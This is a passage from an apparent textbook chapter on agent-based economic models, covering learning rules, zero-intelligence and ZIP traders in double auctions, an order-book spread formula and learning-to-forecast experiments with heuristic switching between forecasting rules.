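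Chanda and colleagues worked from March's article and ran each setting 10,000 times. They found the same pattern, with final knowledge falling from over 80% when most members were slow learners to about 70% when most were fast. When they later saw March's program, they found steps that the article doesn't mention. They left these steps out because they judged them inconsistent with March's theory. Leaving them out accounts for small differences between their values and March's. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, recommend rebuilding a model from its description before consulting the original program, because someone who starts with the program will not notice where the two disagree.

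The main result can also reverse. When Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15% of each member's starting beliefs with wrong ones, final knowledge was about 17% with mostly slow learners and 35% with mostly fast ones. They attribute this to the code filling up with errors at the start, which slow learners are exposed to for longer before beliefs converge.

This reversal may depend on how the program scores knowledge. Chanda and colleagues count the dimensions on which a member or the code is right. A blank code is right on none, so nearly every member scores higher than the code in the first period, and the code copies the majority of the whole workforce. With the extra errors, about 22 members are wrong on a typical dimension and 14 are right, and the code soon becomes wrong on 84% of dimensions. Rodan, who had March's program, scores right answers minus wrong ones. A blank code then scores 0,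 and only about 7 of the 50 members would score higher. Their majority would be right more often than wrong, so the code would not accumulate errors in the same way.

March defines knowledge as the share of dimensions on which beliefs are right, but also reports that it falls to 0 when beliefs are no better than chance, which fits Rodan's measure. The definition of k is unclear too. If six members of the superior group believe 1, four believe −1 and the code has no opinion, all ten differ from the code and k is 10. Rodan uses the majority's margin, which is 2. With p₂ = 0.1, the code adopts the majority view with probability 0.65 if k is 10 and 0.19 if k is 2. Anyone who rebuilds the model should run both versions of each definition.

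### Agents who learn against one another

A market reacts to what agents believe, unlike the reality in March's model. In the earlier example, supplier A can serve only 300 of the 1,000 managers. A simple rule for such a situation is best reply, in which each agent picks the option that would have the highest payoff if everyone else repeated their last move.

In this example, 1,000 managers choose between suppliers A and B by best reply to the previous period's orders. If 168 of them order from A, it has spare capacity, so all 1,000 order from it next and only 225 parts arrive on time. Everyone then moves to B, where 500 parts arrive on time. A now has no orders, so they all return to it. This cycle repeats for ever, and an average of 362.5 parts arrive on time per period, compared with 500 in the rational-expectations equilibrium. If only a tenth of the managers reconsider in each period,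 using the same best-reply rule, the number ordering from A soon stays between 405 and 505, close to the equilibrium of 450.

Best reply requires agents to know what the others did and what each option would have paid. The rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed in 1995 needs only the agent's own results. Each option has a propensity, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its share of all the propensities. After each choice, the agent adds the payoff to the propensity of the option it chose. For example, if two options each start with a propensity of 1 and the agent chooses the first and receives 1, the probability of choosing it again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. As the propensities grow, each new payoff changes the probabilities less, so learning slows down without any change in the parameters. Later versions add forgetting and some experimentation. Payoffs must not be negative,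 because negative propensities can produce invalid probabilities.

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two approaches in 1999 in a rule called experience-weighted attraction. After each round the agent updates an attraction Aⱼ for every option j:

new Aⱼ = (ψ · N · Aⱼ + wⱼ · πⱼ) / new N, where new N = ρ · N + 1

Here πⱼ is the payoff that option j gave or would have given, and N measures accumulated experience. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the option the agent chose and δ for the others. The parameter ψ sets how much of the old attraction carries over, and ρ sets how fast N grows. The agent then usually chooses by softmax.

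| Setting | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| δ = 0, ρ = 0, N starts at 1 | Reinforcement from own payoffs, close to Roth and Erev's rule |
| δ = 1, ψ = ρ = 1 | Fictitious play, which compares what each option would have earned on average against all past moves |
| δ = 1, ψ = ρ = 0, τ close to 0 | Best reply to the last move |

Suppose the manager's attractions are 0.5 for A and 0.66 for B, with ψ = 0.9, ρ = 0, N = 1 and δ = 0.5. Her order from B arrives late, and she hears that A delivered on time to someone else. B's attraction falls to 0.594 and A's rises to 0.95. Learning from payoffs she did not receive keeps her from staying with B and never finding out about A, provided she can observe those payoffs.

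Whether such rules reach an equilibrium depends heavily on the game. Suppose an imitator wants to launch its products in the same season as a leader, and the leader wants to avoid the imitator. If both launch in spring, the leader moves to autumn, the imitator follows, the leader moves back to spring, and so on. Game theorists call this a best-reply cycle. The only equilibrium is for both to choose a season at random, and firms that reply to each other's last move never reach it.

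In 2019, Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer simulated six learning rules, including reinforcement learning, fictitious play and experience-weighted attraction, on large numbers of two-player games with random payoffs. The more a game's best replies ran in cycles, the more often the rules failed to converge. Cycles were rare in simple games and in games where the players' interests coincided, but they dominated in complicated, competitive games. Pangallo and colleagues concluded that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption for complicated, competitive games and that modellers should simulate the learning itself.

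The finding doesn't establish how often real competitors cycle, because real markets are not random draws and firms often design contracts and rules to make behaviour predictable. Modellers can still use it as a check before running a small game, by listing each player's best reply to every move and seeing whether the replies lead to an equilibrium or a cycle.

Learners may also settle away from the equilibrium. If the 1,000 managers choose by softmax and estimate both suppliers' current rates correctly, the number who order from A settles at about 464 with τ = 0.1 and 490 with τ = 1, rather than at the equilibrium of 450. A modeller should therefore compare even stable output with the benchmark.

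### Choosing a rule

The choice should start from what the agents can observe.

| What the agent observes | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own results | Value update with softmax, or Roth and Erev's rule | Getting stuck with a poor option |
| Also what other options would have paid | Experience-weighted attraction with δ above 0 | Crediting agents with information they lack |
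| Also what competitors did | Fictitious play or best reply | Cycles caused by everyone moving at once |
| Colleagues' beliefs and the firm's procedures | A model like March's | Assuming the firm knows who is right |

Two rules that use the same information can still produce different behaviour. The value update leaves the estimate of an unused option unchanged, while experience-weighted attraction with δ = 0 and ψ below 1 shrinks it towards 0. An unused supplier with a good reputation therefore stays attractive under the value update but loses its appeal under experience-weighted attraction. Laboratory or company records that show how long people stay away from an option they have stopped using can help to decide between the two rules.

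Agents that follow these rules do not plan ahead. A manager who knows she will place 1,000 more orders should test A more than one who will place only five, but softmax with a fixed τ does not account for this difference. A trained profit-maximising learner, covered in a later section, may be a better model of a large company with analysts and a long horizon. The simple rules are easier to defend as models of a person who decides under time pressure and sees only the results.

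## Trading rules: how much intelligence a market needs

The purchasing managers kept switching between suppliers because each one reacted to what the others had just done. Many real markets settle down, and economists traditionally credited this to traders who reason about their profits. How much of that reasoning a modeller needs to program depends partly on the rules by which buyers and sellers meet.

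### The double auction and its efficiency

In a double auction, buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asks at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Most modern stock exchanges use a version of it. Economists judge the result by its efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest possible total.

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers can each supply one unit at costs of 3, 5 and 7. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides this gain between them. The total gain is largest when the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 5, which gives 18 − 8 = 10. At any price between 6 and 7, exactly these two buyers and two sellers want to trade, so this outcome is the competitive equilibrium.

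Careless offers can lead to a third trade. If the buyer at 6 buys from the seller at 3, the other two buyers can still trade profitably with the sellers at 5 and 7. The total gain from three trades is 24 − 15 = 9, however the traders are paired, so efficiency is 90%. Efficiency can't fall below this if traders refuse losses and have enough time, because trading then stops after two trades only if the buyer at 6 and the seller at 7 are left, the only pair that can't gain from trading.

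In a simple simulation of random traders, the computer repeatedly picks one buyer and one seller. The buyer bids any amount from 0 to her value, the seller asks any amount from his cost to 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The market realises the full gain of 10 about half the time, and average efficiency is 95%, although no trader learns, plans or tries to get a good price.

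### Gode and Sunder's random traders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder made this kind of comparison in 1993, and Duffy's *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (2004) describes it in detail. Gode and Sunder already knew that people do well in double auctions. In Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment, for example, 11 buyers and 11 sellers knew only their own values or costs, yet their prices came close to the equilibrium of $2.00 within five trading periods.

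Gode and Sunder replaced the people with 12 computer traders, six buyers and six sellers, that made random offers. One type could offer any price from 1 to 200, even at a loss. The other type drew from the same range but couldn't bid above its value or ask below its cost. Business students traded in parallel markets. Trading periods lasted 30 seconds for the computer traders and four minutes for the students.

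| Traders | Average efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% | Very volatile, with no movement towards equilibrium |
| Random, losses banned | 98.7% | Volatile at first, closer to equilibrium later in each period |
| Human | 97.6% | Close to equilibrium after a few periods |

Prices among the random traders with the ban vary less as each period goes on because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. In the small market, the first price can lie anywhere between 3 and 10. Once the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 have traded and left, every later price must lie between 5 and 8. No trader has learned anything, and the next period starts again with the full range.

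Three of the market's rules simplified trading. Each offer was for one unit, each trade cancelled all outstanding offers, and trades took place at the price of whichever matching offer came first. The program *Zero Intelligence Trading Updated*, available on Modeling Commons, implements these rules and lets users turn the ban on losses on or off. Traders with several units also had to trade their most profitable unit first, and Duffy thinks this restriction was important to the results.

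### Market rules and trader behaviour

Gode and Sunder attributed the high efficiency to market discipline, meaning the ban on loss-making bids and offers together with the auction rules. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market could impose the ban. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it has no access to that value. The ban therefore describes how traders behave, and Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that this behaviour, as well as the auction, produces the efficiency.

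They are right about the ban, so the experiment shows that traders need some rationality, but very little. They have to know their own values or costs and refuse to trade at a loss. Even that can be too much to assume. Duffy notes that people in laboratory auctions sometimes bid more than the good is worth to them. A firm that misjudges its costs can also easily sell at a loss.

How much the ban contributes depends on who is in the market. If the three buyers and three sellers could trade at a loss, all of them would eventually trade and efficiency would always be 90%, so the ban adds only five percentage points. If a buyer who values the good at 1 and a seller whose cost is 12 join the market and there is no ban, they trade too, the total becomes 25 − 27 = −2, and efficiency falls to −20%. With the ban, neither of them can trade and efficiency stays at 95%. An efficiency figure is therefore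 hard to interpret without the figure for careless traders in the same market.

Separate evidence indicates that the market's rules matter. When Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and bargain in private in 1948, their prices were volatile and they realised only part of the possible gains from trade. Smith's main change was to make offers public. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports a cleaner test. Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz kept the random traders the same and varied how many unfilled offers the market stored. When it stored more, prices fluctuated less and orders found a match faster. Since the traders had no memory, only the stored offers could have steadied the market.

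Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection is that the random traders' prices don't really converge. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. They got 1.74 from a model whose traders use recent offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, and choose the price with the best expected profit. Random traders are therefore enough for modelling who ends up with the goods, but not how prices move from trade to trade.

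### When random traders fail

In the small market, the buyers' values and sellers' costs are symmetrical around 6.5. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that simple probability calculations predict the gap. They tried four shapes of supply and demand, and random traders reached equilibrium only with the one that Gode and Sunder had used.

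For example, suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 8, and five sellers each have a cost of 5. The equilibrium price is 5, because the three sellers left over would undercut any higher price. In the simple simulation, if each trade is equally likely to take place at the bid or the ask, the buyer at 10 pays 7.5 on average and the buyer at 8 pays 6.5. The average price is therefore 7, which is 40% above equilibrium. Efficiency is still 100%, because both buyers get the good from a seller whose cost is 5. In a full double auction, competition among sellers would bring the average price closer to 5, but it would stay above 5 because no seller asks for less and so no trades below 5 offset those above it.

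Dave Cliff designed a trader called ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus") with just enough learning to solve this problem. Each ZIP trader aims for a profit margin on its value or cost and adjusts the margin as it watches the market. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, gives the following rules for sellers, and the rules for buyers mirror them.

1. If a trade takes place at or above the seller's own price, the seller raises the margin, because it could have asked for more.
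2. If another seller accepts a bid at or below the seller's price, and the seller still has goods to sell, it lowers the margin.
3. If nobody accepts an ask at or below the seller's price, a seller that still has goods to sell also lowers the margin.

The trader adjusts its price using the same error correction as the purchasing manager's learning rule. It sets a target close to the latest offer and moves its price part of the way there. Suppose a seller with a cost of 5 asks for 8, a margin of 60%, and another seller accepts a bid of 6.5. With a target of 6.4 and a learning rate of 0.3, the first seller's price falls to 8 + 0.3 × (6.4 − 8) = 7.52 and its margin to about 50%. The full rule also smooths successive changes. In the market with five sellers, those who haven't sold keep lowering their prices, and the price moves towards 5.

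ZIP traders reached equilibrium in markets where random traders had failed. In a 2001 IBM experiment, they also did better than people trading in the same markets, scoring 1.03 on average against the people's 0.876, where 1 is the profit a group would make at equilibrium. But trades in that experiment consistently took place away from the equilibrium price that theory predicts.

How well a trading rule performs also depends on the other traders. Todd Kaplan's "Sniper" beat more than 30 rival programs, some of them far more sophisticated, in a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. Sniper waits until bids and asks are close together or time is running out, and then takes the deal. It does badly in a market full of Snipers, because they all wait for others to make offers. A modeller should therefore test a trading rule both against copies of itself and in a mixed population.

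Other experiments changed the market itself. Duffy describes one in which Paul Brewer and colleagues gave traders a new unit to buy or sell as soon as they had traded one, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. People's prices tended to converge, but random traders' prices did not. In another, by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox, sellers paid a large cost only if they chose to trade at all, so whether trading was profitable depended on how many others traded. People did much worse than in an ordinary double auction, and random traders did worse still.

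Random traders may also be too easy to exploit. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to search for strategies that would do better in a market of random traders than the traders' own, and found some. Real traders who could find the same strategies would stop trading at random.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

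Real exchanges store unfilled orders in an order book. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and can stay in the book, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, which is a cost to anyone who wants to trade immediately.

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested a model in which all these orders arrive at random. It needs four numbers. M is the number of shares per minute in market orders, L is the number of shares per minute in new limit orders for each percentage point of price, C is the share of waiting orders that traders cancel per minute, and S is the size of an order. The average spread is then approximately

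spread = (M/L) × (0.28 + 1.86 × (S × C/M)^(3/4)).

Suppose M is 1,000, L is 10,000, C is 0.1 and S is 500. Then M/L is 0.1%, S × C/M is 0.05, and the spread is 0.048% of the price. If M doubles, the spread rises to 0.079%, because impatient traders use up the best offers faster than patient ones replace them. If L doubles instead, the spread halves, and a second formula predicts that the variance of price changes falls to a quarter.

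Farmer and colleagues derived both formulas before they looked at the data. They then measured the four numbers for 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange over 434 trading days, using about six million orders and cancellations. The formulas explained 96% of the differences between stocks in average spread and 76% of the differences in how fast prices wandered. The only free choice was the range of prices within which to count orders, which they had to set because real orders cluster near the best prices, while the model spreads them evenly.

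Eleven stocks are a small sample, and the comparison shows only that the formulas rank and scale the stocks correctly relative to one another. According to *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007), the model doesn't predict the absolute size of spreads and price movements, or the shape of their distributions. Its prices also reverse direction too often. In a real market, somebody would make money by betting on the reversals.

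The model also takes the flow of orders as given. Traders may think hard about whether to wait or trade at once, and their reasoning would affect M, L and C, which the formula takes as inputs. The results therefore show that the order book predictably turns impatience into wide spreads, but not that traders are impatient for no reason. Farmer and colleagues leave the explanation of order flow to later work, and *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes the "low intelligence" models that followed, which base the random orders more closely on data.

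### Random traders as a lower benchmark

Gode and Sunder's traders are a lower benchmark, at the opposite end from fully rational traders. Gode and Sunder did not offer them as a description of people. Ladley explains that any pattern such traders produce can come from the market's rules, while any pattern they fail to produce needs something more, such as learning or strategy.

In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should make no difference, but in laboratory markets it lowers prices. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found the same effect among random traders, who have no strategy to change. The ceiling cuts off the highest asks. A seller with a cost of 3 who picks asks at random up to 10 will ask 6.5 on average, and a ceiling of 8 lowers that average to 5.5. The fall in prices is therefore no evidence that people change their strategy in response to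 a ceiling, which is how researchers had explained it.

However, Ladley also reports that a price ceiling introduced after the market has settled has no effect on people's prices. Random traders have no memory, so a ceiling lowers their asks whenever it is introduced. The result for people is evidence that they learn, and a richer trading rule should be able to reproduce it.

Othman (2008) found that random traders with widely differing beliefs reproduced the prices observed in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and used this to argue against theories that credit those prices to expert traders. Experts may still influence the prices, but showing that they do requires other evidence, such as records of who traded and when.

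Random traders are less useful as a lower benchmark if the modeller adds too many rules to their behaviour. Duffy and Ünver used nearly random traders to reproduce the bubbles and crashes that people create when they trade an asset whose value declines over time. These traders base their offers partly on the last period's average price, and they become less likely to bid and more likely to sell as time passes. Duffy and Ünver also chose the settings that best fitted the human data. The result shows that a bubble doesn't require traders who buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price. But the growing tendency to sell helps produce the crash, so the result is weak evidence that the auction's rules alone cause crashes.

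The comparison is fairest when the random traders have the same values, costs, time and market rules as the traders under study, and when the modeller fixes their range of offers in advance. The range matters because a modeller can change the average price just by raising the highest permitted ask. Cliff (2021) has since designed a random trader whose distribution of offers can be tuned, so it is easy to test several. If a result holds for only one distribution, the modeller can't attribute it to the market's rules.

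## Forecasting rules: how expectations move prices

Gode and Sunder's random traders know what a good is worth to them and never have to look ahead. But a farmer who plants now and sells at harvest, or an investor who buys a share to resell it, has to forecast a future price, and that price depends partly on what everyone else forecasts. The same forecasting rule can stabilise prices in one market and destabilise them in another.

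### Two markets that differ in one sign

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people forecast a price, and their forecasts determine it. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 78 people, mostly students, in 13 groups of six. Each person forecast their group's price for 50 rounds. After each round, participants saw the price and their own past forecasts, but not other participants' forecasts. A forecast earned 1,300 × (1 − error²/49) points, or nothing if it missed by 7 or more.

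In seven of the groups, higher forecasts raised the price:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

In the other six, higher forecasts lowered it:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

The noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first equation describes a market with positive feedback, such as one for shares, in which investors buy more when they expect the price to rise. The factor 20/21 is 1/1.05, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5% per round. The second equation describes a market with negative feedback, such as one for a crop, in which producers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. If everyone forecasts 60, both equations give (20/21) × 63 = 60, so 60 is the rational-expectations price in both markets.

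*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report of the same experiment, explains why the two equations are so alike. In the research group's previous experiments, participants forecast two rounds ahead in share markets but only one in crop markets, so nobody could tell whether the forecast horizon or the sign of the feedback had caused the results. This time only the sign differed. Participants received a general description of their market but not its equation, because the researchers did not want them to work out the number 60 and settle on it.

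### What people did

In all six negative-feedback groups, prices jumped about at first and then settled close to 60, usually well before round 10. In the seven positive-feedback groups, prices mostly swung slowly around 60, and in two groups it was unclear whether they would settle there.

People agreed much faster under positive feedback. In each of those groups, at least four of the six members were forecasting within 5% of the actual price by round 4, while the negative-feedback groups took until round 8. Heemeijer and colleagues describe the positive-feedback markets as showing "fast coordination" and "slow convergence", and the negative-feedback markets as showing the reverse.

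They also split the squared forecast errors into disagreement among group members and error in the group's average forecast. After they excluded rounds with obvious slips, error in the average forecast made up over 60% of the total on average in both kinds of market. People who never saw one another's forecasts were therefore making largely the same mistakes.

### One rule in both markets

Suppose everyone moves their forecast halfway from their last forecast to the last price. In the first round all six forecast 50, and there is no noise.

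| Round | Negative feedback: forecast | Negative feedback: price | Positive feedback: forecast | Positive feedback: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 69.52 | 50.00 | 50.48 |
| 2 | 59.76 | 60.23 | 50.24 | 50.70 |
| 3 | 59.99 | 60.01 | 50.47 | 50.92 |
| 50 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 56.93 | 57.08 |

Let e be the distance of the forecast from 60. Under negative feedback, the price is (20/21)e from 60 on the opposite side, so the midpoint between forecast and price is e × (1/2 − 10/21) = e/42 from 60. Under positive feedback, the price is (20/21)e from 60 on the same side, so the midpoint is e × (1/2 + 10/21) = (41/42)e from 60. Moving the forecast to the midpoint therefore removes almost all of the error in one round under negative feedback, but only about 2% under positive feedback, where halving the error takes 29 rounds.

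The same rule also stabilises Muth's market from the section on benchmarks, where price swings kept growing when firms expected the last price to repeat. Moving the forecast halfway to the latest price shrinks the error there to a quarter of its previous size each round.

The payoffs give people in a positive-feedback market little reason to look for the rational price. In round 1 their forecast of 50 is 10 below the rational price, but it misses the actual price by only 0.48 and earns 1,294 of a possible 1,300 points. If one of the six participants knew the equation and forecast 60 while the others forecast 50, the price would be 52.06. That participant would miss by 7.94 and earn nothing, while the others would earn 1,187 points each. Forecasting 60 earns points only if enough of the others do it too.

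*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) describes a participant in a related experiment who forecast exactly 60 in the first four rounds. Most of the group expected less, the price stayed well below 60, and the participant switched to following the trend.

### How trend-following produces long swings

A trend follower expects the last price change to repeat. If the last two prices were 50 and 51, the forecast is 52. When all six participants follow the trend under positive feedback, prices develop as follows.

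| Round | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50.0 | 51.0 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.7 |

The price rises past 60 because everyone expects the rise to continue. But each round's price is always 1/21 of the way from the average forecast back to 60. Far above 60, this pull slows the rise a little each round, trend-followers then expect a smaller rise, and eventually the price falls. One full swing takes almost 29 rounds. Although the price moves between 50 and 67.5, no forecast misses by more than 0.4, so everyone earns at least 99% of the points.

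How strongly people extrapolate determines whether price swings die out. If they forecast the next price by adding c times the last price change to the last price, the swings shrink when c is below 1.05 and grow when it is above. With c = 1.3, each peak or trough is more than six times as far from 60 as the one before, until something such as a price limit stops the growth.

Under negative feedback, the same trend-following rule fails immediately. After prices of 50 and 51, the forecast is 52, which produces a price of 67.6. The next forecast is 84.2 and the price is 36.9. The forecast after that is 6.2 and the price is 111.2. People who follow the trend earn no points, so they have a strong reason to drop the rule.

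### The rule fitted to participants

Researchers can estimate each participant's rule by regressing their forecasts on what they had seen. Much of this work uses a first-order rule, which looks back only at the last price, the last forecast and the last price change:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × last price change.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, who ran the same experiment with language models instead of students, describe what the coefficients mean. The table adds the two rules worked through above.

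| a | b | c | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Always forecasts the rational price |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Expects the last price to repeat (naive) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Never changes the forecast |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Moves halfway to the last price |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Expects the last change to repeat |

Colucci and Valori (2014), in *A model of expectations*, quote the 2009 article's findings. Under positive feedback, participants typically combined the last price with their own last forecast and extrapolated the trend from there. Under negative feedback, they typically took a weighted average of the last price and the equilibrium price.

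The second finding needs care in a simulation, because the researchers put the number 60 into the regression and never gave it to participants. A participant who has watched the price stay near 60 for 20 rounds could behave the same way by averaging past prices. If a change in demand moved the equilibrium to 70, an agent with a built-in 60 would go on forecasting 60, while one that averages past prices would gradually adjust.

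The first-order rule also fitted 63 of the 84 participants in the earlier share-market experiments that Anufriev and Hommes studied, typically explaining over 80% of the variation in their forecasts. The price equation in the basic version was again (20/21) × (average forecast + 3), with slightly different noise, but participants had to forecast the price two rounds ahead.

Seven groups played under identical conditions and produced three different patterns. In two groups the price moved slowly towards 60, in two it kept swinging, and in two it swung widely at first and then settled. In the seventh, a participant apparently typed 5.25 instead of 55.25. A model in which all participants use one fixed rule can reproduce any one of these patterns, but it can't explain why identical markets differ.

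### Switching between rules

Anufriev and Hommes explain the differences with a model in which people switch between forecasting rules. William Brock and Cars Hommes introduced this kind of switching in a 1997 model of a crop market, where firms choose between an accurate forecast that costs money and the free assumption that the last price will repeat. Near equilibrium the free rule is almost as accurate, so firms stop buying the accurate forecast. Their naive forecasts then drive the price away from equilibrium, and the errors grow until the accurate forecast is worth buying again. If firms switch readily enough, prices can fluctuate irregularly indefinitely without outside shocks.

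The agents of Anufriev and Hommes choose among four free rules, each of which participants in the laboratory had used in some form.

| Rule | Forecast | Price if everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × own last forecast | Creeps towards 60 |
| Weak trend | last price + 0.4 × last change | Creeps towards 60 |
| Strong trend | last price + 1.3 × last change | Swings more and more widely |
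| Anchor and adjust | 0.5 × (average of all past prices + last price) + last change | Swings that die out slowly, or persist if there is noise |

In every round, the simulation scores the rules and then adjusts their shares.

1. Each rule's fitness U becomes minus its latest squared error plus η times its old fitness. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, is the agents' memory.
2. A fraction δ of the agents keep the rule they have. The rest choose afresh, each rule with a probability proportional to e^(βU). A rule's new share is therefore δ × old share + (1 − δ) × e^(βU)/(the sum of e^(βU) over all rules).
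3. The average of the four forecasts, weighted by these shares, goes into the price equation.

The second step uses the softmax formula from the section on learning, with β equal to 1/τ. In Brock and Hommes's original version, agents had no memory of earlier errors and all reconsidered in every round (η = 0 and δ = 0).

Anufriev and Hommes use β = 0.4, η = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, which they found by trial and error. Suppose each rule starts with a quarter of the agents, and the rules' first errors are 3 for adaptive, 2 for weak trend, 1 for strong trend and 2 for anchor and adjust. Only a tenth of agents choose afresh each round, and 61% of them take the strong trend rule, so its share rises from 25% to 28.6%. If the errors stay the same, its share reaches 68% after ten rounds.

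Because agents switch between rules, a market's early prices affect its later behaviour. If the price rises early on and the strong trend rule predicts it well, more agents adopt that rule, which strengthens the trend and makes the rule still more accurate. If the price is calm at first, the adaptive rule predicts well, and its use keeps the price calm. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2013), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, applied a version with only an adaptive and a trend rule to the 2003 experiment. Agents moved towards the trend rule under positive feedback and the adaptive rule under negative feedback, consistent with the errors calculated above.

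Two programming problems are common. First, β depends on units, as τ does. Changing from euros to cents means dividing β by 10,000, because the errors are squared. Second, e^(βU) can become too small for the computer to store. With β = 0.4, this happens once the latest error exceeds about 43. If all four rules miss by that much in a crash, the program divides zero by zero. Subtracting the highest U from all four values of U before taking exponentials prevents this without changing the shares.

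### How well the switching model fits

Anufriev and Hommes predicted each round's price from the actual prices in earlier rounds. The next table gives the mean squared error of these predictions for four of their 20 markets.

| Model | Steady convergence | Lasting swings | Shrinking swings | Bubble and crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations | 10.82 | 9.32 | 300.99 | 138,314 |
| Naive | 0.05 | 2.45 | 141.06 | 15,896 |
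| Adaptive | 0.04 | 4.61 | 210.33 | 28,323 |
| Weak trend | 0.14 | 1.13 | 92.22 | 8,996 |
| Strong trend | 0.66 | 0.81 | 90.59 | 2,909 |
| Anchor and adjust | 0.48 | 0.66 | 66.26 | 16,066 |
| Four rules, fixed equal shares | 0.17 | 0.66 | 67.66 | 7,460 |
| Four rules with switching | 0.11 | 0.29 | 41.34 | 2,931 |

The bubble occurred in an experiment in which participants could forecast prices up to 1,000 instead of 100. The price climbed close to 1,000 for more than 25 rounds and then crashed. In the model, the strong trend rule's share passed 90% as the price rose and collapsed when the price hit the limit.

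Rational expectations do worst in every market because they predict a price near 60 throughout. The best single rule differs between markets, and the switching model comes close to it or beats it in each one. Some of the switching model's advantage comes from averaging four forecasts, since in the two markets with swings, giving the four rules fixed equal shares already does about as well as the best single rule. Switching cuts the error further, by more than a third in one of these markets and by more than half in the other.

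These are predictions one round ahead, an easier test than generating a whole price path. When Anufriev and Hommes simulated 50 rounds without feeding in actual prices, the model reproduced the three patterns, but the timing and size of the swings were hard to match. They also had to set the starting shares separately for each pattern. For example, roughly equal shares gave convergence, and a 66% share for the strong trend rule gave shrinking swings. The model therefore shows how identical markets can develop different price patterns, but it can't predict which pattern a new market will follow.

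The parameters are also uncertain. When Anufriev and Hommes fitted them to each market, the best β ranged from 0.13 to 10, the highest value they allowed. In one market with growing swings, the fitted version had an average squared error of 15.0 when forecasting new rounds, compared with 9.8 for the version with preset parameters. Using the preset values and checking a few others is safer than fitting three parameters to 40 prices. Prices alone reveal little about rules, as a later section discusses. Anufriev and Hommes have published their data and MATLAB files, so modellers can test their own code against the original.

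### Forecasting rules in a whole economy

A forecasting rule in a laboratory market affects one price, but in a simulated economy it also affects production, jobs and investment. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021) observe in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* that few agent-based models build explicitly on research into how people form expectations. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2020) put rules like those of Anufriev and Hommes into a model with 250 firms, 10 banks, workers and a government. The 200 firms that make consumer goods forecast their own sales and set production and investment accordingly. Workers spend all their wages, so if most firms expect high sales and hire more workers, sales rise. This is positive feedback, as in the share market.

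When every firm used the naive rule, expecting last period's sales to repeat, average unemployment was 4.7%, output fell by more than 3% in 6.6% of periods, and the mean squared forecast error, as a fraction of the forecast, was 0.072. The next table gives the results for other rules as multiples of these figures, averaged over 50 runs. "n.s." marks differences from the naive rule that were not statistically significant.

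| Rule | Unemployment | Frequency of crises | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.30 (n.s.) | 0.61 | 0.96 (n.s.) |
| Weak trend | 0.69 | 1.05 (n.s.) | 1.84 |
| Strong trend | 2.34 | 3.08 | 7.73 |
| Anchor and adjust | 0.89 (n.s.) | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Switching between the five simple rules | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| Adaptive, weight estimated by regression | 4.55 | 1.62 | 7.53 |

The strong trend rule destabilised the economy, as it does the share market. But less accurate forecasts did not always mean worse economic performance. When firms switched between rules, they forecast less accurately than naive firms, yet unemployment was 60% lower.

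The "sophisticated" firms in the last row use the adaptive rule, but once they have at least five observations they estimate its weight from up to 40 periods of their own sales. They did much worse than firms with a fixed weight of 0.65, and unemployment averaged about 21%.

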